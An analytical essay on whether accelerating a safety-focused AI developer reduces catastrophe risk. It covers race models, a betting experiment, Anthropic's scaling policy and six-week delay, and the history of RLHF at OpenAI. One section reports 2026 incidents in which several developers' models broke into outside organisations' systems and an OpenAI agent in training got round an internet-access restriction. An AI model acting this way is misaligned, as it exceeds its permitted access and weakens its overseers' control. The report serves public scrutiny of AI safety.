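The model's teams differ only in capability. They all dislike disaster equally and face the same trade-off between speed and safety, so a given lead is equally safe whichever team holds it. The speed claim, however, depends on a lead being safer with the favoured team. Armstrong and colleagues mention several refinements they left out, including unequal enmity, imprecise knowledge of capabilities and a race that unfolds over time, but their examples don't include a team that is more careful than the others.

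One can add such a team to the model by hand, and the result counts against the speed claim. Suppose the favourite leads by 0.3 and always insists on complete safety. With enmity at 1, the rival can win with a safety of just under 0.7 and has no reason to go lower. The favourite loses, but the chance of disaster is about 30%, compared with 70% if it had competed to stay ahead. A careful developer could therefore do more good in this model by refusing to race than by winning. This holds only if the rival knows that the favourite will hold back, wants to avoid disaster itself, and has no other competitor to worry about. At least the last condition does not hold for real AI companies.

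The chance of disaster also depends on the number of teams. With enmity and μ both at 1 and every capability public, it averages 67% for two teams and 83% for five. This counts against founding another frontier developer, however well-meaning, unless it differs from the others in ways the model leaves out. With two teams, the chance falls to 50% if neither knows anything about anyone's capability, including its own. A public release that shows rivals exactly how far behind they are could therefore do harm even if they learn nothing about how the released AI works.

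### What people do when they fall behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race of this kind for money. They recruited 471 people through the online research platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Each person played a company competing against one other. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round. Players got 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

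The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would affect how they played. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and 64% of the time in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

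The clearest pattern came from an unplanned analysis. When a player's opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing it next were about 1.8 to 2.4 times higher. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would then choose Unsafe 65% to 70% of the time. The effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057) in another version of the analysis, which gave each pair of players its own baseline.

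The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, each step of lead cut the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only when both players had just played Safe. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. For a player who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a bigger lead was estimated to increase the odds of playing Unsafe. A simpler analysis, which did not separate these situations, also linked a lead to slightly more Unsafe play, but the result was not significant.

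These results give little support to the idea that a wide lead makes competitors in a race more careful. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can be careful because a distant runner-up has nothing to gain by being less careful. In the experiment, players who fell behind seem to have kept taking risks, and their opponents tended to respond to Unsafe moves by playing Unsafe themselves. A favoured developer with a long lead could therefore face a reckless rival, and might copy some of its recklessness. Winners had also played Unsafe more often than losers on average, as one would expect in a game where playing Unsafe moves a player ahead faster.

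But only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so gambling carried little risk for anyone who was losing. A real company that causes a catastrophe while in second place harms everyone, including itself. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. The researchers warn against treating the link between one player's move and the next as causal. People playing about ten rounds for a few pounds are also a poor stand-in for the board of an AI company. The experiment is a reason to doubt that a distant runner-up will give up, but it doesn't measure how much risk real runners-up would take.

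### Less time at each level of capability

Faster development can raise the risk even if no company becomes more careless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that safety researchers need time to learn from each generation of AI before a more capable one arrives. They assume "for simplicity" that a racing developer moves twice as fast as it otherwise would. Each generation then stays at the frontier for half as long, so researchers have made less progress by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. If more capable systems are more dangerous, this shortfall matters more as capability grows.

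Defenders can reply that better models speed up safety research, an argument that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider, but this doesn't cancel the loss from doubling the pace. Suppose that four successive generations of models last six months each and allow 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of safety progress a month. Researchers make 90 units in total. If the pace doubles, each generation lasts three months and they make 45. The total halves however much the models speed up the research, because researchers have half as long with each generation.

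The reply works better for a developer that hurries through the early generations and then slows down. If it spends three months on each of the first two generations and nine on each of the last two, the whole process still takes 24 months, but researchers make 117 units of progress. So the argument about lost time is strong only against a developer that won't slow down near the end.

Some preparation hardly speeds up. Legislatures need time to pass laws, and countries need time to negotiate agreements, even if their officials have excellent AI assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that tests for dangerous abilities lose much of their value when a developer can't risk stopping after a bad result.

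The doubled pace is only an illustration, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer no evidence for it. An engineer, or even a whole company, is unlikely to double the speed of the field. In the example above, a 5% faster pace at every level would remove about 4 of the 90 units. Moreover, the pace that matters is that of the most capable models anywhere, which may differ from the favoured developer's. A company that speeds up while behind takes no time away from safety research at the frontier unless it makes the leader hurry.

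### Did Claude 3 make OpenAI hurry?

Anthropic's release of Claude 3 in March 2024 set off a long argument about whether the company was staying close to the frontier without pushing it forward, as Karnofsky's small version of success requires. Anthropic had a reputation for doing so. One LessWrong user recalled talking with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in late 2022 and understanding that the company would release only second-best models and wait for others to move first. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had formed a similar impression. But a researcher who later joined Anthropic had looked into its strategy beforehand and never thought it had promised this. When later asked directly, the company denied having such a policy and said it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead of other models on release.

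The broken expectation is a separate matter from the effect on OpenAI, though people often argued about both at once. *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a post defending the release, held that people worried about superintelligence should be happy about it. A critic replied that the post had ignored the main complaint, that Anthropic's staff had misrepresented the company's plans. If that complaint is right, it is a reason to trust Anthropic less, but it doesn't show that OpenAI sped up.

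Riggs tried to separate the ways the release could have done harm. To bring its next model forward by three months, OpenAI would have to shorten some part of the work. It needed a model better than Claude 3, so it could hardly cut training, but it might shorten safety testing or product development. Riggs worried less about that one model than about the possibility that OpenAI would keep testing less once its models had become dangerous. OpenAI could also move people and chips from alignment to capabilities. Riggs thought this unlikely in the short run, because the two kinds of researcher have different skills and motives, and OpenAI could take resources from other products first.

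Riggs doubted that Claude 3 would make OpenAI release anything sooner, but thought OpenAI might invest less in alignment than it would have with a bigger lead. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling far more capable AI. Riggs would have been quite concerned if OpenAI had taken this away, and added that people would have heard about it. Later in 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team, and the press reported that it had never kept the promise. This is little evidence that Claude 3 was to blame, because if OpenAI never handed over the computing power, the problem began before Claude 3's release.

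Riggs also considered whether Claude 3 might have given away useful ideas. Riggs called the likely effect marginal, but guessed that at worst it could bring advanced AI forward by three months. Under the illustrative figures used earlier, a three-month speed-up would outweigh the benefit of making a careful developer several percentage points more likely to win.

In a LessWrong discussion of whether Anthropic shortens timelines (the time until very advanced AI), one participant answered "at least a little", though not by much. The participant argued that because there are few frontier developers, each one adds pressure on OpenAI to release products with less care. This can happen even if OpenAI's managers never think about extinction, because they also delay releases to fix bugs and security holes. The participant thought that Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic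 had probably shortened timelines much more.

The same participant was more convinced that Anthropic made the race worse by talking openly about gaining a durable advantage, which could encourage more companies and governments to race and to see each other as enemies. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this raises enmity (e). A leader with a lead of 0.3 would halve its safety if enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, even if no developer had become faster.

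OpenAI's response to rivals is clearer in later events. According to Fortune (2025), its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. He put more resources into ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI had taken three months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, but 9to5Mac relayed a report that it would release GPT-5.2 within a month of GPT-5.1, sooner than expected. It did so on 11 December. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, denied that the model was a direct result of the code red. She may well have been right, because the ten days between the memo and the release are very little time to build a model, though enough to bring forward the release of one that is nearly finished.

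Anthropic had a similar effect in March 2026, when OpenAI decided to concentrate on coding tools and business customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools* described this as a direct response to Anthropic's success with businesses. Simo told staff that this success should be a "wake-up call", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*. om.co's *OpenAI Has New Focus (on the IPO)* (2026) argued more cynically that OpenAI had chosen such phrases for outsiders, since admitting a weakness makes a company look clear-eyed to investors. But it accepted that the underlying change was real.

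Both episodes fit Riggs's guess that OpenAI would take resources from other products before it took them from safety. That somewhat eases the worry that competition will make a rival careless, but does less to ease the worry that it will speed the rival up. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI, and may be an early stage of AI speeding up its own development. A rival that drops side projects to work on coding could therefore bring dangerous AI closer even if it tests its models as carefully as before.

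### The race to the top

Anthropic's supporters hope that competition can also spread good behaviour. In a race to the top, one developer adopts a safety practice, and customers, employees or governments press the others to match it. The best example is the responsible scaling policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a similar document, the Preparedness Framework, in December, and Google DeepMind published its version in May 2024.

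Riggs doubted that OpenAI would have written such a policy if Anthropic had not existed. But the idea seems to have come from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, so OpenAI might have got it from METR directly. Riggs also raised the possibility that Anthropic is teaching other companies safety methods that won't work. In that case, copying them would give everyone a false sense of security.

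Rivals copied the general form of these policies more readily than the demanding promises. *Have we already lost?* recounts that many of the later policies were weaker than Anthropic's, and that Anthropic itself later dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI reportedly broke its promise to provide computing power for alignment. By contrast, training models on human ratings spread easily because it made products better as well as safer. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that companies copy safety practices that demand little or help sell the product.

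This supports an objection to relying on voluntary safeguards. Safety tests take time and computing power, and a company whose model fails may have to retrain it. If nobody enforces the tests, careful developers slow down to run them while reckless ones skip them. Investors may then prefer the faster companies, whose better models help them build the next ones sooner. Every new safeguard would put the careful developers further behind. Caution can also reduce sales. In 2026, after a dispute with the Defense Department, the US government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with federal contractors.

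The weakest part of this objection is the assumption that safeguards slow a company down much, since Anthropic has kept up with its rivals so far. If safeguards do slow companies down that much, the remedy is to require the same ones of every developer. A careful developer could help by showing that a safeguard is practical, even if it isn't in the lead.

When Anthropic published its scaling policy, its best public model, Claude 2, was clearly weaker than GPT-4. The main success of the race to the top therefore supports having a careful developer near the frontier, but is only weak evidence for making that developer faster. Defenders of speed could argue that rivals would copy a market leader more eagerly, because its success would show that safeguards don't drive customers away. So far, though, voluntary commitments have weakened even as Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI.

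## Would the favoured developer gain a lead and spend it on safety?

The speed claim holds only if the careful developer gets clearly ahead, rather than just catching up, and its managers then give up some of that lead for safety work. Anthropic is the natural case to examine, because most people who make the argument today have it in mind and because it has stated in writing what it would do with a lead.

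### How long leads last

Leads have been short since early 2024. The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at a little over three months. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, the top spot changed hands 17 times, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

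These figures count models, so they include cases where a company beat its own record. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counted 12 times since GPT-4's release when the record passed from one company to another. If Claude 3 Opus was the first of these, the record has passed to a different company every two or three months since then.

On Epoch's scores for the first half of 2026, Anthropic was level with OpenAI or slightly behind it. On 5 February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.9. OpenAI pulled ahead with GPT-5.4 Pro a month later, and Anthropic took twelve weeks to match it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of it just under seven weeks later. These 0.3-point gaps are too small to mean much, since Epoch's uncertainty range for Fable 5 runs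 from about 158 to 169. Some of that uncertainty probably affects every model alike, but we can't tell from these scores alone which company was ahead in June.

The companies seem to have stayed close since then. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a 30 November essay in which Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

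The companies that Dickens compared with Anthropic were further behind in the spring of 2026. A test version of Grok 4.3, which xAI released in April, scored lower than OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. Meta's Muse Spark, also released in April, roughly matched a model OpenAI had released in December. *Have we already lost?* counts this as a reason for optimism, because both companies had far more computing power than Anthropic but struggled to build models as good. One commenter was not convinced, because xAI was about to release a much larger model.

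This is mixed evidence for the speed claim, because it suggests a faster Anthropic would mostly displace OpenAI or Google rather than xAI or Meta.

### Leads that outsiders can't see

Comparisons of public releases can also get the order wrong, because a company's best model may be unreleased. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, since attackers could have used it to find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that access to the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. So Anthropic may have had the better model that spring, even though OpenAI's public model scored higher. But OpenAI could also have had a stronger unreleased model.

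A company's lead may not grow once AI systems do much of the research, although many people expect it to. *2028* argues that a country's lead would grow because more chips allow more experiments, the experiments produce better algorithms, and the resulting models help build their successors.

Suppose the leader is two months ahead, and research runs twice as fast once a company's models reach a certain level. When the leader reaches that level, it makes four months' worth of normal progress in the next two months. The runner-up then reaches the same level, doubles its own speed, and covers the same ground in two months. The gap in capability has doubled, but the runner-up is still two months behind. The lead in time grows only if the runner-up is slower at the same level of capability. With fewer chips, for example, the runner-up might manage only one and a half times the normal speed, and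 it would need about two months and three weeks to cover the same ground.

AI-driven research would help a favoured developer that had more computing power than its rivals. In early 2026 Anthropic had less than several of its rivals, so AI-driven research could just as easily lengthen OpenAI's lead. Anthropic could partly make up for its shortage of computing power by keeping its best models for its own researchers, so that rivals could neither use them nor train on their answers.

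Even an unchanged two-month lead would be more useful for safety, because AI systems could do more alignment research in that time. But a company that paused for a month would give up two months of progress at the ordinary pace, which its managers might find harder to accept.

### A lead over China is not a lead over OpenAI

Anthropic argued in *2028*, published in May 2026, that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. To get it, governments would have to close loopholes in chip export controls, stop Chinese companies from training their models on the answers of American ones, and promote American AI abroad. Anthropic put the existing lead at "at least several months". Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A lead of 12 to 24 months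 would be about two to three times that average.

Anthropic argues that this lead would help safety because close competition would push companies to release models with less testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also gave evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. In an American government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern misuse by people, and may be a poor guide to how well Chinese companies would control a far more capable system. But they are more concrete than most comparisons of how careful developers are.

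Every American developer shares the national lead, including the ones that Anthropic's supporters trust least. If OpenAI is six weeks behind Anthropic and China is two years behind both, Anthropic can stop for only six weeks before OpenAI catches up. It could use the rest of the two years only if OpenAI, Google and the others slowed down too, by agreement or by law. A national lead is therefore mainly useful to a government that wants to slow the whole industry. That approach is closer to Greenblatt's Plan B, which relies on the US government, than to his Plan C.

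The reasoning about close competition also applies within the United States. If a tight race with China would make companies test less, the tight race already under way between Anthropic and OpenAI should do the same.

### What Anthropic has promised to do with a lead

Anthropic originally pledged to pause whether or not it had a lead, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive had told TIME that one-sided commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

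An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with promises that depend on what competitors do. The first three rows of the table paraphrase these promises, and the last row describes a situation they don't cover.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only while it believes that it has a significant lead |
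| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor uses a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Rivals are close, and at least one lacks a strong safety case | No promise to delay |

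A highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that this means overall AI capabilities would advance twice as fast, which is more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity. It also said that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

The first promise is the closest thing to a written commitment to spend a lead on safety, but Anthropic could easily find that it doesn't apply. Rivals keep their best models private, so it will be hard to get clear evidence that none of them is close. The policy also doesn't define a significant lead in months. Managers who are unsure whether they are ahead have no obligation to delay, and the seven-week median suggests that they will often be unsure.

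Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had found it hard to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had moved slowly, and some protections seemed impossible for any single company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND, for example, had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible.

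Another reason given in the policy is that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do frontier safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Defenders of speed can fairly cite this policy. If Anthropic will delay when it has a big lead but not when it has a small one, helping it get further ahead could make it more careful. But the same condition makes a narrow win by Anthropic more dangerous than it would have been under the old pledge, assuming the company would have kept that pledge. The promise also applies only once the lead is big enough, so an engineer who adds one week to a three-week lead probably doesn't change what Anthropic has to do.

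People disagree about how much the old pledge was worth. In a LessWrong discussion of the rewrite, one reader argued that an early description of such policies had discussed escape clauses and relied mainly on government action. Another accepted this but thought it would be odd to read a promise to delay "if needed" as applying only if everyone else delayed too. If Anthropic would have abandoned the pledge under pressure anyway, dropping it early mostly gave the public a more accurate idea of what the company would do.

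The rewrite also made it harder for Anthropic to justify a risky model by pointing to its rivals. If it goes ahead with such a model largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks, the report justifying the decision must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints some of the directors. When the risk across the industry is high, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and protections with its competitors' and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. An April update let the trust request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. These rules don't require a delay, but they require more people to agree before Anthropic goes ahead without one.

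### The six-week delay

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic slowed down anyway. In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and other safety projects.

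This is the best evidence so far that Anthropic will give up speed for safety. Six weeks is nearly as long as the median model has stayed at the top, and Amodei called the delay very substantial for that reason. Moving staff may matter even more, because it could slow the company's capabilities work for longer than six weeks. The timing made the decision harder in one way, because Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*) and new shareholders rarely welcome delays. But the share sale had raised $81 billion, which makes a delay much easier to afford.

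But Anthropic may have given up less than it seems. It kept selling its existing models, and it could recover some of the time by shortening later stages of training. Outsiders can't check whether pretraining would otherwise have started in November. Six weeks is also less than the two to nine months that Greenblatt's Plan C assumes. Amodei still thought stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

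Suppose an engineer's training method had earlier saved Anthropic six weeks. In effect, she made up for this delay, which is how her theory of impact is supposed to work. But if OpenAI had copied her method, it would have gained six weeks too, without having to spend them on safety.

Amodei didn't say that Anthropic had a long lead, and he described the delay as significant because rivals were so close. If Anthropic will slow down without a long lead, its care depends less on speed than defenders of the speed claim assume, and they have less reason to speed it up.

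### Can people rely on Anthropic's promises?

A forecast of what Anthropic will do under greater pressure depends partly on how one judges its leaders. In late 2025 Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, argued at length against trusting them. Some of his charges, especially those about private lobbying in Europe, rest on anonymous sources and deserve less weight. Others concern public documents and statements.

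Samin repeated the complaint from the Claude 3 debate that Anthropic had misled people into thinking it would not push the frontier, and added that its leaders had given prospective employees the same impression. When a LessWrong user raised this with several employees, some replied that Anthropic had never explicitly committed to holding back, though it might have been generally trying to do so at the time.

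An AI safety researcher gave a different reply. He thought it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier, and that the world would probably be worse if its staff had resisted more. But he also thought its leaders had been either dishonest about what they would do or negligently bad at predicting it. Either way, what they say about their future conduct is a poor guide to how they would use a lead, which is a problem for the speed claim even if he is right that the outcome was good.

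Samin doubted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust has much power. He suspected that Anthropic's unpublished agreement with its investors might stop directors appointed by the trust from dismissing the chief executive. He also described severance agreements that barred some former employees from criticising the company or revealing that they had agreed not to. Anthropic changed the practice in July 2024, after an outsider publicised it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the practice had conflicted with the company's mission. He said that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them, but a former employee replied that his had explicitly forbidden it. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promised that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists.

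The lobbying charges centre on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required frontier developers to write and follow safety plans. Anthropic asked lawmakers to let the state sue only when a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, and it opposed creating a state agency to set safety requirements. It argued that the field was too young to have established best practices, so detailed rules could do harm. By Samin's count, lawmakers met eight of Anthropic's nine requests at least in part, but the company still didn't formally support the bill.

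Amodei's position has since changed considerably. In his November essay, Ortutay reports, he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees, and a way to block the training or deployment of models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. This answers part of Samin's criticism. But publishing an essay is easier for a company than supporting a particular bill that would slow it down, so the company's conduct when such a bill comes up will be better evidence than the essay.

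Samin also found that Anthropic's changes to its commitments consistently reduced its obligations. If the company's leaders were revising their promises because they were learning, some revisions should have made the promises stricter. Anthropic removed a promise to plan for a pause from its scaling policy without announcing the change. In October 2024, according to Samin, it also dropped a promise to define each safety level before training models that might need it, and the policy's changelog records that decision only under March 2025. In May 2025, a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic stopped requiring security at the model's safety level to withstand sophisticated insiders. It explained that few employees could steal a model, so the threat did not significantly affect the risk.

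The February 2026 rewrite fits Samin's pattern, but the trust's new powers and the November delay do not. Even honest leaders might have loosened their commitments repeatedly because competition kept pushing them to. That would clear them of bad faith, but their promises would still be hard to rely on, since competition may be fiercest when AI is most dangerous.

### Is Anthropic more careful than its rivals?

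Samin granted that other AI companies had behaved worse over regulation, and Anthropic only has to be more careful than whoever would otherwise win for the speed claim to hold. In the summer of 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which gave an unusual chance to compare them. The table draws on KTVU's list of incidents in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

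| Developer | Whose systems its models broke into | How the incident came to light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, an AI company | Hugging Face detected an intrusion, and OpenAI announced about a week later, on 21 July, that its AI was responsible |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced its findings on 30 July |
| Meta | One company | Meta blamed a misconfigured security test in early August |
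| Google | Three companies, in May | Google disclosed the break-ins on 18 September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal* |

How each case came to light is better evidence of a company's care than the number of victims, which shows little because all four companies failed to contain their models. Anthropic found its own cases by searching its records, which compares well with Google's disclosure after a journalist's inquiry. But Anthropic announced them nine days after OpenAI's admission, which may have prompted the search. The need for a review also suggests that nobody had recognised the break-ins when they happened.

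Anthropic and OpenAI then slowed some of their work. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access, it paused further work on its most capable models. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to KTVU, OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised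 behaviour.

Pauses don't directly measure care, because a company whose models cause more trouble also has more reasons to pause. Judged by pauses alone, OpenAI would look at least as careful as Anthropic, since shelving a model weeks before its release is probably a bigger sacrifice than postponing the start of the next one. But OpenAI mostly acted after something had gone wrong, while Amodei said that Anthropic's November delay followed no incident. That difference is less clear than it sounds, because Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations a few months earlier, and the delay was meant to improve alignment and security.

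The pauses also came under heavy public attention, so they may not show what either company would do in private. They were responses to break-ins by today's models, and stopping would be much harder if a company believed that it and its rival were both weeks away from superintelligence.

Still, OpenAI held back a valuable model while its rivals were close behind, when defenders of speed would expect a less careful developer to release it. The record of 2026 therefore fits a modest gap in care between Anthropic and OpenAI better than a wide one, though it provides little evidence about xAI. In the earlier worked example, a gap of five percentage points allowed only about three days of acceleration.

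## What happened when safety researchers advanced AI capabilities before?

Other people advanced AI for the sake of safety before Anthropic's supporters did. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI who worried about catastrophic AI developed a new training method, pushed for larger language models and built a model that could browse the web. They gave safety reasons for this work, which led to ChatGPT. Their reasons were more about research than about who would win a race, so the case is not an exact precedent for the speed claim. But they also had to weigh a benefit to safety against lost time, and some of them have since explained in public how they weighed the two.

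### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

The training method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. If someone types a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. RLHF makes it far more likely to answer. OpenAI's version for InstructGPT, a model it announced in early 2022, had three steps.

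1. People write good answers to a sample of requests, and the model learns to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many new requests, and people rank them. A separate reward model learns to predict the rankings by giving every answer a score.
3. The language model answers more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty stops the model from drifting too far from where it started.

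If the reward model gives two answers the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance. People need to compare only a limited number of answers, because the reward model can then score as many as the training requires. But the method rewards whatever people like, so if they can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, the model being trained learns to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct.

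### From a safety project to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, who later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021), knew about this weakness from the start. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he worked on the method anyway. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate a model's actions by their likely consequences and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He expected basic versions to run into trouble, and he had remedies in mind in which AI systems would help people with the rating. But most machine learning researchers he talked to took no interest in the remedies because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He thought a working version of RLHF would change their minds.

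Christiano considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. The first project, in 2017, went surprisingly well. Geoffrey Irving then led a larger team that had applied RLHF to language models by 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some of the team, led by Ryan Lowe, then applied it to OpenAI's products, which produced InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021.

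Meanwhile Amodei was pushing OpenAI to build larger models. The fullest account of his reasons is *What just happened?* (2026) by Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021. Ngo writes that Amodei argued that better safety research required more capable models, and that he led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving recalled that the team had struggled to get language models to obey instructions and then decided to make the models stronger. Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted a bigger lead over China, and that Christiano opposed the scaling internally. A book by Sebastian Mallaby counts Christiano among the supporters of aggressive scaling. Mallaby was describing the scaling up of GPT-2, which Christiano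 told Ngo he had not supported.

The next case was WebGPT, a project to let a GPT model browse the internet. John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI since its founding, was working on it by 2021. Ngo remembers him giving a safety reason for it, roughly that models would be more honest if they could look things up. This attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. Another former colleague, commenting on Ngo's post, remembers telling everyone involved that the argument was obviously not a good theory of impact.

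As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT took much of its code from WebGPT and ideas from InstructGPT. A researcher who had been on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF and dropped only the unreliable browsing. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A Reuters report quoted under Christiano's post said that it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January, making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

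Nobody in the later debate seriously disputes this chain of events. Safety-minded researchers were responsible for several of the most important steps, but not all of them. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, and Alec Radford's early work on pretraining at OpenAI had nothing to do with alignment.

Ngo withdrew one detail, his criticism that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even the paper on scaling laws. Readers had replied that OpenAI delayed the paper for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it at all.

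### How much sooner did dangerous AI become?

Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not in the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020 and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

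Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thought this left out the most important effect. He estimated that ChatGPT's launch led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano at first called the figure unreasonable. But Habryka was counting all spending on AI, including spending inside Google and Microsoft, and he put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was happy to accept a 2% to 5% increase in that total.

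They still disagreed about how much sooner general-purpose AI would arrive because of it. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into general-purpose AI than most AI spending does, and would do three to five times as much to bring it closer. He also saw a small chance that the launch had made a huge difference to the race between Google and Microsoft.

| Who made the estimate | What sped AI up | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
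| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | His own work, 2017 to 2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
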